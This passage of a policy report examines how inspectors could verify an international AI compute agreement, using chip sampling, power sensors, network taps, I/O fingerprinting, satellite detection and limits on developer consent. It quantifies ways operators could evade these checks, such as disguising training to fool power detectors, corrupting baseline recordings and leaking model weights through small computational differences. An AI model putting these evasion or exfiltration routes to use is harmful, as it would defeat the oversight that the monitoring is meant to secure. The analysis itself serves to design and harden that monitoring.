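| 1,000 (1%) | 95% | About 300 | 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 100 (0.1%) | 26% | About 3,000 | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP |

The last column uses the same speeds as before. A sample of 300 would be more than enough for an agreement with the European threshold, because a violator with 1,000 chips could not reach that threshold in 90 days. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a much lower limit of 10^24 FLOP. A violator with 100 stolen chips could finish a run banned under that limit in about ten months, so inspectors would need either the larger sample or frequent visits.

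Inspectors would also have to draw the sample from the whole registry. Suppose the 100,000 chips are spread equally over ten sites and all 1,000 missing ones come from a single site. If inspectors check 300 chips at one randomly chosen site, they have only a 10% chance of choosing the one with missing chips. If they check 30 chips at each of the ten sites, they have a 96% chance of finding at least one missing chip. The visits should happen at the same time, or under seals, so that nobody can move chips from one site to fill a gap at another.

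Inspectors must choose which chips to check after the owner has declared where each one is. In American end-use checks, analysts instead pick the shipments that look most suspicious. That is sensible when officers are scarce, but it doesn't allow them to estimate how much they have missed. An agreement could combine a random sample, to limit how much theft could go undetected, with targeted visits to follow up intelligence.

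Honest mistakes in the registry would also produce discrepancies. If one entry in 200 is wrong because of a typing error or an unreported repair, a sample of 300 has a 78% chance of turning up at least one discrepancy, even if nobody has stolen any chips. The owner would need a few days to produce the chip or explain the error before the discrepancy counted as a violation. Sampling would also miss any chips that were already unaccounted for when the registry began, because it tests only those on the list.

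## Whether inspectors can confirm compliance without learning secrets

Inspectors can count chips without learning how a laboratory trains its models, but checking what the chips compute could expose those methods. Several proposed devices would examine the machines and show inspectors only whether the laboratory had complied. Some parts have worked in small trials, but the complete systems exist only as designs.

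### What could leak

The most valuable secret is a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. An inspector or inspection device might also expose the training code, the training data, customers' questions and the model's answers, or military work on the same cluster. As Daley warned, a rival could learn about the host's computing capacity and the timing of its next model without seeing any files.

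These secrets differ greatly in size. The weights of a large model might fill a terabyte, so a device that releases very little data protects them best. A new training method might fit in a sentence that an inspector could memorise, so the device protects methods only if nobody from the other side reads the code. It protects timing least, because even the verdicts can reveal it.

### The nuclear information barrier

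Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. Measuring the radiation from a sealed container could confirm that it holds a warhead, but a detailed measurement could also reveal the warhead's design. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes the usual remedy, an information barrier, which is equipment that takes the secret measurement and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such equipment in the Trilateral Initiative, and Britain and Norway later designed a version together.

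The British-Norwegian device had a gamma-ray detector and a control unit with a green light and a red one. According to *Investigating the method of UK* (Reistad, Syed and colleagues, 2019), the device checked whether the object contained plutonium-239 and checked the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240, which helps to distinguish weapons material from other plutonium. The UK government (2012) dates the first two prototypes, one built in each country, to 2009.

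The choice of test can reveal secrets, because the criteria for recognising a real warhead describe its features. Inspectors could avoid this by comparing each object with a "golden copy", a warhead they already accept as genuine, but they would first have to confirm that the copy is genuine.

A harder problem is whether both sides can trust the equipment. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) points out that a barrier shifts the difficulty from verifying the warhead to verifying the barrier. The host may fear that a barrier built by the inspectors stores or transmits the measurement, while the inspectors may fear that one built by the host has a hidden function that turns the light green on command.

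New START addressed the host's fear by letting it examine the equipment that inspectors brought. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) explains that inspectors had to send the equipment, or copies of it, 30 days ahead. The host could partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination, with an inspector present, and kept it in storage between uses. Because the host had the equipment for long periods, the inspectors had less assurance, but the treaty's measurements were simple. Eight hours would not be enough to examine a computer that analyses AI training.

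Britain and Norway tried to satisfy both sides by agreeing on one simple design made from cheap commercial parts. But they are allies, and their exercise used a radioactive cobalt source instead of a weapon, so neither had much reason to cheat. The 2026 neutron-beam proposal would remove digital electronics from the measurement, so there would be fewer places to hide a function.

### The equivalents for AI

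Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations on its own. One is espionage, which doesn't require the host's permission and gives the host no control over what the other side learns. The table covers the other five. Interviews and whistleblowing share a row. Baker and colleagues pair re-running with sensors, but it has its own row here because it needs separate equipment.

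| Method | What the inspector learns | Whom each side must trust | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which code and data produced a model, or only whether they obeyed the rule | Both must trust the chip's designer and manufacturer | Commercial versions exist, but states could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | A sample or fingerprint of the data passing between machines | Both must trust the tap, unless each can check it independently | Taps exist, but the analysis is unsolved |
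| Power and other sensors | Roughly how much the chips computed, and sometimes what kind of work | The host must know what the sensor records; the inspector must know that nobody has altered it | Small trials and simulations |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Whether the samples match the declaration | Both must trust the cluster that repeats the work | Needs a cluster that both sides have secured |
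| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whatever staff disclose, on purpose or by accident | The host must trust the questioners; the inspector must believe that staff can speak freely | Could start with little preparation |

Chips could keep the most complete record. A feature called secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, which could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties put encrypted data into a program that both have read beforehand. Inspectors could use it to test a model without seeing the weights or revealing the test questions to the host. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-technology organisation.

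The partners in that pilot were cooperating, whereas a state trying to cheat would have the chips in its own buildings and could attack them for years. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security features of this kind. Flaws in the hardware usually can't be repaired after manufacture. China would also have to rely on American-designed chips to report accurately on American data centres, which seems unlikely after the dispute over alleged backdoors in Nvidia's H20. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters that record its operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an operator can access them through the chip's firmware.

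Network taps avoid some of these problems because the two sides can design them together and fit them to existing clusters. Traffic between servers runs at about a tenth of a terabyte a second, so a tap there would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds and would have to keep only a random sample. Individual chips exchange around a terabyte a second, and tapping the links between them would mean redesigning proprietary hardware. Baker and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to prove from the recorded data that a cluster ran only the declared program. The sample might also contain pieces of the model, so the analysis would have to take place somewhere the host considered safe.

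Sensors reveal less, and inspectors could use them for compute accounting, in which the operator declares every large job and how long it ran. Inspectors estimate the cluster's total work from its power use and other physical signs, subtract the declared jobs and check whether the remainder is large enough for a violation. An error of 3% on the 90-day run of 100,000 chips described earlier would leave about 9 × 10^24 FLOP unexplained. This is just below the European threshold but nine times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, so the method suits a high threshold much better than a low one.

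Power is also an imperfect measure of computation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) assumes an operator who controls the chips' clock speed, their number formats and the values they process, all of which affect how much computation the chips can do with a given amount of electricity. The paper adds that a meter can't by itself confirm that the declared work ran. A power reading could match the declaration while the chips were doing something else, so inspectors also need to re-run samples.

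Inspectors could interview the people who work on a model, who know things that meters don't record. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers interviews and whistleblowing straightforward to introduce. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A violation might need far fewer accomplices, and AI that takes over engineering work would reduce the number further. Hosts could limit leaks by agreeing with inspectors on a narrow list of questions, but a rival's officials could still use regular meetings with engineers to look for recruits.

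### What the trials of 2026 found

In the most detailed trial, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200. The sensor records the current while the chip does its permitted work (here, answering requests and sitting idle), and software flags any later pattern that looks different. Inspectors need neither the operator's code nor examples of cheating.

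Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of electrical current and tried five ways of disguising forbidden training. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training. When training alternated with permitted work, it detected all 188 test episodes, typically within three seconds of the first training step, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

The weak point was the original recording. If inspectors forgot to record some permitted activity, the software raised constant false alarms, so they would notice the mistake. But an operator who trained a model during the recording could make the software treat training as normal. In one test, adding 18 five-second stretches of training to 340 stretches of permitted work stopped the software detecting one kind of hidden training at all. That is a minute and a half in a recording of about half an hour. The software still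 recognised undisguised training, so a simple check would not have exposed the fault.

Inspectors would therefore have to control the chip closely while making the recording, so they would need more access at the start than later. The trial also used a small model on a single chip, and the simulated cheater did not adapt its disguise to the detector. More importantly, all training was forbidden in the trial. Daley's agreement would allow training, so inspectors would have to tell declared training from other training, and these may look much more alike than training and non-training work do.

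Kimpson also summarises two trials from 2026 in which researchers used labelled examples to teach software to recognise AI training. Gargiulo and Kulp measured a chip's current and identified training with 97% accuracy on families of models absent from the examples. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% using readings from the chips. Detection fell as low as 48% in the first trial and 43% in the second when training was disguised in ways the examples did not include. A further test in the first trial raised detection to at least 98%. These results suggest that inspectors should not rely on anticipating every disguise.

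A power meter for the whole building would be easier to install than one for each chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the regular rhythm in power use that training produces as thousands of chips repeat the same step together. In simulations, their method found at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small experiments, this disguise also required 93% to 267% more computation to get an equally good model. A 90-day run would need 174 to 330 days on the same cluster, which would give inspectors more time to find it. Nobody knows yet whether these figures hold for large models or real buildings.

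These trials measured how well an operator can hide work, not how much a rival could learn from the readings. A record of the building's power use could reveal when training runs start and stop and how long each step takes. A sealed device could protect that information by analysing the readings on site and reporting only suspicious patterns, but both sides would have to trust the device.

### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

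*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes putting a tap that neither side has to trust on a cluster's outside links, which carry far less data than the links between chips. The tap relies on a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data. Any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data.

An answer leaving the data centre would pass through the following steps:

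1. A filter overwrites any optional fields in the answer's address information, where an operator could hide a message. The replacement values come from a digital coin toss. Each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and a calculation combines the two, so neither side controls the result.
2. The filter holds the data briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, because the operator could also signal through the timing of messages.
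3. A processor that the inspectors trust calculates a hash of the content and sends only the hash to them.
4. A passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive. The operator repeats the calculation to confirm that nothing else is going out.
5. The operator keeps the original data. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching data to a secured facility.
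6. The facility repeats the computation and checks that it produces the same hash.

The splitter serves the same purpose as dismantling did under New START, because the host does not need to know what is inside the inspectors' processor if it can see everything that comes out. Inspectors can likewise watch everything that comes out of the operator's equipment.

A hash protects long messages much better than short ones. AI models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a typical model has a vocabulary of about 200,000. If each hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, the inspectors could calculate all 200,000 possible hashes in advance and use them to read the customers' answers. The design avoids this by putting at least ten tokens in each message or covering many messages with one hash.

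A successful check proves that the sampled traffic came from the declared work. With enough checks, inspectors could also conclude that the cluster had little time left for anything else. The tap is meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving the cluster, but it does not directly prevent that work or show whether the declared work obeys the agreement.

The largest remaining gap is in the AI's answers. Repeating a computation on AI chips can give slightly different results, so the facility must accept small differences, and an operator could hide information in them. The paper estimates that about 0.1 bits per token could leak this way. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Faked equipment failures could carry only about 1,000 bits a day, so sending the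 same model that way would take more than 20 million years.

Making computations exactly repeatable would close most of the gap in the answers. Engineers have already done this for cases where the hardware, software and grouping of requests stay the same, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software for doing it at scale. The operator would have to record those conditions and share them with the secured facility.

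The estimates are for a data centre that answers customers' requests. Training produces little outgoing traffic, and a finished model can stay where it was trained. If the operator used a hidden model to answer customers, the answers should fail the check, because the declared model would not produce them. But a hidden model used inside the building for weapons design or AI research could deliver valuable results in a few sentences. The tap is therefore better at stopping the theft or secret sale of a model than its use on site. It also works only if the building has no other connection to the outside, such as a concealed radio.

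The design remains a concept, although its main components are on sale. A software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. The paper cites existing equipment that filters traffic at the higher speed, and estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. In the worst case, a cluster of 100,000 chips would need to store about 1.26 million terabytes of traffic a year, on disks costing roughly €22.5 million, which is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

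The title's claim that no mutually trusted processor is needed applies only to the tap. The secured facility that repeats the work would receive the original data, so both sides would have to trust its processors.

### One training run, from declaration to verdict

Inspectors could combine Baker and colleagues' methods to check a single run. Suppose the operator of the 100,000-chip cluster declares a 90-day run of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

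Before the run starts, the operator gives the inspectors hashes of the training code and of the data in the order the run will use it. The hashes don't reveal the code or data, but the operator can no longer change either unnoticed. During the run, the cluster saves a snapshot of the unfinished model every minute and sends the inspectors its hash. If each of the 129,600 snapshots took 10 terabytes, the disks would cost about €23 million at the price used in the fingerprinting paper, compared with about $3 billion for the chips at $30,000 each. Sensors also record the cluster's power use during the run.

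After the hashes are submitted, the two sides use a joint coin toss to select 300 of the minutes. For each one, the operator brings the code, the data and the snapshot from the start of that minute to a smaller cluster that both sides have secured. The inspecting side supplies and guards the machines. The host controls the room around them, blocks radio signals, monitors the cables and checks that nobody carries data out. The machines repeat the minute of training and compare the result with the next snapshot. If the records for 1% of the minutes were false, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those minutes.

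Repeating 300 minutes of work by 100,000 chips takes 500,000 chip-hours, which is about three weeks on a secured cluster of 1,000 chips or about four days on a cluster of 5,000. The inspectors could spread the checks over the 90 days so that they would not have to wait until the end for a verdict.

A match does not prove that the operator did the declared training, because it might be able to invent snapshots that pass. The secured cluster would therefore also test for forged records, though Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which tests would be sufficient. The inspectors would then compare the declared work with the sensor readings to see whether the chips could also have done an undeclared run.

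Finally, the secured cluster reports that the run is consistent with the declaration, that it is inconsistent, or that the tests were inconclusive. With only three possible answers, the report reveals less than two bits of information. The inspectors also know the run's duration and size, but the operator had to declare both anyway.

Secrets are hardest to protect when an inspection is inconclusive. A fixed program leaks the least information but can't follow up an unexpected result, while a human expert who investigates further will remember what the investigation revealed. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI system might eventually investigate and then have its memory erased, though they don't know when such systems will be reliable enough. Until then, the parties would need to agree on how much more inspectors could see after an inconclusive result. Otherwise, an inspecting state might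 keep raising doubts in order to see more.

The secured cluster is the least certain part of the plan. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of jointly trusted computing "a tall order". Chinese inspectors would want the same Nvidia chips to repeat an American run closely, but they may suspect those chips of containing hidden functions. They could ask the operator to convert the code for chips they trust, but the results would match less exactly. Imitating an AI chip entirely in software costs about 10,000 times as much as using the chip, according to an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed, so inspectors could use this method to check only tiny samples.

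Mathematical proofs might eventually replace some of this re-running. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the operator commits to a model's weights and to every intermediate value in a computation, then answers spot checks on them. The operator does not publish the weights but must make public the model's architecture (how its parts connect), which a leading laboratory might also regard as secret. The method covers a model's answers but not its training.

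### A test of leakage

Baker and colleagues recommend running pilot projects, then having world-class experts, perhaps including intelligence agencies, attack the equipment before anyone manufactures it in quantity. To show whether leakage was tolerable, two teams would have to attack the same equipment on the same settings. One team, working for the host, would try to hide a training run, while the other, working for the inspecting side, would try to learn secrets. Either test alone would prove little, because a device that always reported compliance would leak nothing, and one that let inspectors read everything would catch most cheating.

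The trial could use a working cluster of a few thousand chips. The host would make 40 secret yes-or-no choices by coin toss and carry them out, such as whether to use a certain method in a run or put military work on a certain rack. Two groups of analysts would then try to work out the choices. One would receive only what a rival could already get, including satellite pictures, electricity figures and publications. The other would also receive everything from the inspection. If the second group did no better than the first, the inspection would have added little. A group guessing at random would get about 20 choices right, and would get 30 or more right only about once in 900 attempts, so a serious leak would be easy to distinguish from luck.

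Before the trial, the two governments would have to decide which secrets mattered and what detection rate they needed. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the trial would measure how much access inspectors need to deter cheating and how much the host can safely allow. If no setting of the equipment met both requirements, the design would fail even with more political goodwill.

A joint trial would be seriously limited because intelligence services would not show a rival their best methods. Each government would therefore also need to attack the equipment in private, and repeat the tests as AI improved its analysts' tools. Destroying the raw readings soon after each verdict would reduce the risk that a rival could later extract more information from them, but it would also remove the evidence needed to resolve a dispute over the verdict.

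## Whether inspectors would find a violation in time

Sensors, network taps and secured clusters can check only the chips that inspectors know about. A state that wanted to break an agreement could misuse a declared data centre or train a model in an undeclared building. Inspection deals much better with the misuse of a declared site, because inspectors have its address, a list of its chips and a record of its earlier work, and an operator who keeps them out draws suspicion. If inspectors still can't tell what the chips are doing, they could fall back on the power-off rule that Scher and colleagues propose. None of these measures helps with an undeclared site until somebody finds it.

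### Why the search for hidden chips fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an agreement into three tasks:

- keeping monitored chips within the rules
- bringing new chips under monitoring
- finding existing chips that nobody has declared

Searching for hidden chips will probably be the first inspection task to become unworkable as the computing needed for a violation falls.

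The first two tasks deal with chips one at a time. An inspector can watch a chip equally well whether a violation requires 100,000 chips or 100, although monitoring costs more when more people are able to cheat. Tracking chips from the factory also covers shipments of any size. In a search, however, inspectors look for a building, and a smaller data centre is harder to find because it uses less power, employs fewer people and looks more like its neighbours. There are also far more small data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

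The first two tasks also have a last resort. If monitoring fails, the operator can cut the power to the building, and if tracking fails, governments can stop the chip factories. Koopmanschap and Barten consider both tasks technically solvable today partly for this reason. That is a lenient standard, since no government would want to take either step, but there is no such last resort for a hidden building.

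If states tracked every new chip, they would have to search only for chips made before the agreement. The stock of AI chips is growing fast, so the longer states take to agree, the more chips they will have to find.

### Chips that nobody has located

Koopmanschap and Barten take their figure of 20.2 million chips from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. The figure measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, not the number of physical chips. For example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts one Google TPUv7 chip as about 2.3 H100s.

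Koopmanschap and Barten say that Epoch had identified the buildings housing 15% of this total, but the percentage is older than the total. PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI* ("Satellites will unmask hidden AI factories") dates it to November 2025, when it was about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. *Largest AI Data Center* puts the located share at 26% on 31 March 2026, or 5.2 million out of 20.2 million. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives an estimated 44%, at 86 sites, by September.

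This rapid improvement is a poor guide to how easily anyone could find a secret site. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that researchers find data centres through company announcements, news reports, databases and social media as well as satellite images. A government hiding a data centre would try not to leave those public traces. The 44% figure mostly reflects how openly companies build and how hard the researchers have looked.

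Owners are easier to identify than buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to named companies. About 1.1 million of the others belonged to Chinese companies that Epoch does not list separately, and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller known firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million with no known owner.

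A government can order a company it knows about to declare where its chips are. Five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), so Washington could collect most of its own declaration from them. American inspectors would have a harder task in China, because the Chinese total leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024. The example cluster contains about that many, although some of the smuggled chips were older and slower, and they probably went to many buyers.

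Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million unaccounted-for chips as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That bound is too high to be reassuring, because a million H100s could perform 10^27 FLOP in 29 days, enough to reach even the highest limit in the proposals they compare. The cluster's need for about a gigawatt of electricity is a better reason to doubt that it exists.

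### What satellites can see

Cooling equipment makes a large data centre easier to spot from above. A 10-megawatt cluster of about 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit into a building of 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a row of cooling towers beside such a small building is unusual, since only 3% of American commercial buildings under about 18,000 square metres have a cooling tower. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or hotel, and a cluster of 100 has no distinctive outward sign.

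Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts and may miss smaller ones. They base this on one study, in which Joshua Clymer's image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Four sites is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that someone could deliberately hide clusters of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

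Satellites are more useful once analysts know where to look. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares pictures of a data centre at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna. On 21 April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but a picture taken on 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had exaggerated its progress. The same kind of pictures would also expose a state that understated its progress to hide a violation.

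The second case is xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. Counting the cooling units gave an estimated power use of 200 to 500 megawatts, a range that includes the published figure of 300. Photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 also showed 35 gas turbines at the site, when the available permits covered 15. After complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite picture from October shows 12. However, a rival state would need permission to fly an aeroplane over the site.

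The Federation of American Scientists finds satellite images better for tracking construction than for finding unknown sites. The images do not show the chips, and a smaller data centre inside an existing building may look like any other business.

Other instruments can add to the pictures. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) reports that a NASA satellite detected pollution from the gas plant that powers xAI's newer site, Colossus 2, and tracked it as the plant increased its output. A private gas plant would therefore not necessarily keep a very large data centre secret. But Colossus 2 draws nearly a gigawatt, nearly a hundred times the 10-megawatt line, and the satellite instrument takes its hourly measurements over the contiguous United States, not China.

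Even a good estimate of a site's power does not show how much computing it can do. Epoch's analysts studied Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, and calculated from its cooling equipment that it could support 286 megawatts. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* ("China has the energy, but not the chips") reports that the analysts had to estimate the number of chips from Huawei's sales. Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much work with the same power, so an analyst who guessed the wrong chip could badly misjudge the site's computing capacity. An inspector inside could settle the question by looking at the racks.

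### How long a violation takes

A cluster of 10,000 chips is near the limit of what satellites reliably detect. If each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second and the run uses 40% of that capacity, the cluster performs

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day.

The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The table shows how long the cluster would take to reach three possible limits, and the chance that at least one inspection would happen during the run. It assumes the inspections come at random times in a year and the whole run falls within that year.

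| Limit | Time to reach it | Chance with 2 visits a year | Chance with 12 visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | About 3 days | 2% | 9% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 15% | 63% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 289 days | 96% | Over 99.9% |

Inspectors visit nuclear facilities about twice a year on average. At that rate, inspectors of data centres would nearly always be on site at some point during a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but almost never during one of 10^24. Monthly visits would not help much in enforcing a limit of 10^24. Equipment that keeps records between visits could reveal a short run at a declared site, but inspectors would learn of it only after the model existed unless they received the readings immediately.

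Notice periods matter in the same way. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a host must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council's call, in which time the cluster could complete about a third of a 10^24 FLOP run. The chemical weapons timetable allows a delay of up to five days, long enough for the cluster to perform 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A run that started when the notice arrived would then break the lower limit of 10^24 before inspectors got in. But five days is less than 2% of the time the cluster would need to reach a limit of 10^26.

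Inspectors who arrive late could still prove a violation at an undeclared site, because the chips should have been registered and are harder to get rid of than the record of a computation. A limit on a cluster's speed has a similar advantage, because inspectors can check it on any day. One proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison sets this limit at 10^19 FLOP per second, exactly the top speed of these 10,000 chips. But if inspectors find proof only after training has finished, the violator will still have the model.

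Inspectors have the best chance of preventing a violation at a large hidden site before the chips are running. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Eighteen months is nearly 200 times as long as the cluster needs for 10^24 FLOP, so watching construction and equipment deliveries would probably gain more time than cutting a notice period from five days to one. Data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, and Baker and colleagues suggest examining the records of the companies that supply them. Inspectors would get much less warning if a state used an existing building.

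### Better algorithms shrink the target

All these times get shorter as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, a model that now takes the 10,000-chip cluster 289 days to train would take 96 days next year and 32 the year after.

A violator could instead use the improvement to make the cluster smaller. Finishing a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips today, which draw roughly 32 megawatts. In a year, fewer than 11,000 chips could produce an equally capable model in the same time, and in two years about 3,600 could. A cluster of 3,600 chips would draw less than 4 megawatts, well below what satellites can reliably detect.

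Inspectors visiting a data centre could not tell whether the operator had a better training method, because the building, the chips and the electricity meter would look the same either way. The parties could lower the threshold every year to compensate, but inspectors would then have to search for smaller clusters among many more ordinary buildings.

Chips are also improving. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year, which would let a hidden site do the same work with less power. Tracking new chips should reduce this problem by keeping the latest ones out of hidden sites, but it can't keep out better algorithms, which don't require a physical shipment.

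### Research that needs few chips

The draft treaty would restrict some AI research for this reason, but much of that research needs very little equipment. Aaron Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study of the new methods in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100s, or about 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight H100s could do that much computing in under four days. The draft treaty requires registration starting at 16 H100s, so a researcher could legally own eight without registering them, and inspectors would have no reason to visit. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

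A secret research group would probably want a large cluster eventually, because many ideas that work on a few chips fail in larger models, and the benefit of several of the most important methods depends on the scale of training. Under most agreements, the largest clusters would be monitored.

Scher suggests reviewing the code of training runs on those clusters for unfamiliar methods. This would make the results of the secret research harder to use, though it would not stop the research itself. The review would need access to the training code and would miss a new method that a state both developed and used at hidden sites.

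Researchers may be easier to find than small clusters. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers can advance the most capable AI, and considers whistleblowers and intelligence services the best means of detecting a secret project. He would pay informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by giving them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and might offer asylum to their families. Informants will become less useful if AI systems take over the research.

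### Making cheating slow, costly and risky

Defenders of inspection can reply that it only has to make cheating less attractive than keeping the agreement, even if it misses some hidden chips. A violator who uses a small cluster to avoid detection by satellites also has to train more slowly. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take nearly eight years on 1,000 chips, and the model might be of little use by then.

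The longer a violation takes, the more likely it also is to be discovered. Suppose a hidden site has a 5% chance of discovery in each month of construction or operation, whether through an informant, a supplier's records or a satellite. A state that spent 18 months building a site for 10,000 chips and 289 days training to 10^26 FLOP would have about a 76% chance of being caught before it finished. If it needed only 10^24 FLOP, the risk would be about 60%, nearly all of it during construction. If it could also prepare an existing building in three months, the risk would fall to about 15%. Nobody knows the true monthly chance, and it would be lower for a smaller site, but the comparison shows how much deterrence depends on violations taking a long time.

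A ban might itself slow the violator down. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* informally estimates that outlawing such research would cut effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Scher calls the figure speculative. If it is even roughly right, algorithms would improve more slowly and the threshold would stay useful for longer. The estimate is more plausible for companies and academics than for a secret government project, whose staff would not expect their own state to prosecute them.

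The reply is persuasive when a violation would bring only a modest advantage and discovery would bring a heavy penalty. It is weaker if a government expects one successful run to give it lasting dominance, since even a 24% chance of escaping detection might then seem worth taking. The penalty matters as much as the chance of discovery, but Koopmanschap and Barten don't discuss what other states would do after finding a violation.

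A lower limit on training compute gives inspectors less time to find a violation. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors would have months to find a 10,000-chip cluster, but states could legally train much more capable models. A limit of 10^24 FLOP leaves a larger safety margin as algorithms improve, but the same cluster could pass it in three days. The strictest agreements would therefore depend most on finding hidden clusters before they start training, which is hardest when the clusters are small.

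## Whether AI developers would open their data centres

Governments would sign an agreement on AI, but private companies own most of the world's AI chips and the code that runs on them. Inspections would therefore depend on what those companies accept or what a government can force them to accept. So far, leading American developers have let in a few researchers of their own choosing, mostly American.

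### Whose consent an inspector needs

Up to four parties could obstruct an inspection. The host state decides whether foreign officials may enter the country and work there. The data-centre operator controls the building and can show inspectors the racks, serial numbers and electricity records. A cloud tenant, which rents the machines, controls the software on them. The AI developer owns the training code and the model's weights. One company may fill several of these roles, as when a developer trains models in its own data centre.

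Inspectors need the cooperation of only the host state and the operator to count chips. They usually need the tenant and the developer to cooperate as well if they are checking a training run, because the operator may be unable to read what its customers are running.

Data centres often have foreign operators. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) catalogued 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, together worth $360 billion. They used investment as a rough measure of computing capacity.

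| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Other company or body from the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | Negligible | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run about three-quarters, by value, of the projects with a known operator. The data come from public reports up to the third quarter of 2024, and Richardson and colleagues warn that the figures probably understate how much Chinese companies operate.

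A state may regulate its own companies' conduct abroad, so Washington could order an American company running a data centre in Norway to declare its chips. Norway could also regulate the data centre because it is on Norwegian soil, and the customers' governments might claim authority over the customers' data. Richardson and colleagues point out that control depends on enforcement and the company's cooperation as well as on a legal claim. Under an AI agreement, the United States could probably collect records from many data centres abroad, but it could not promise Chinese inspectors entry to one in Norway.

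Only five countries had both American and Chinese operators: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. These would be sensible places for a trial, because one host government could apply the same inspection rules to both sides' companies.

### What the law can compel

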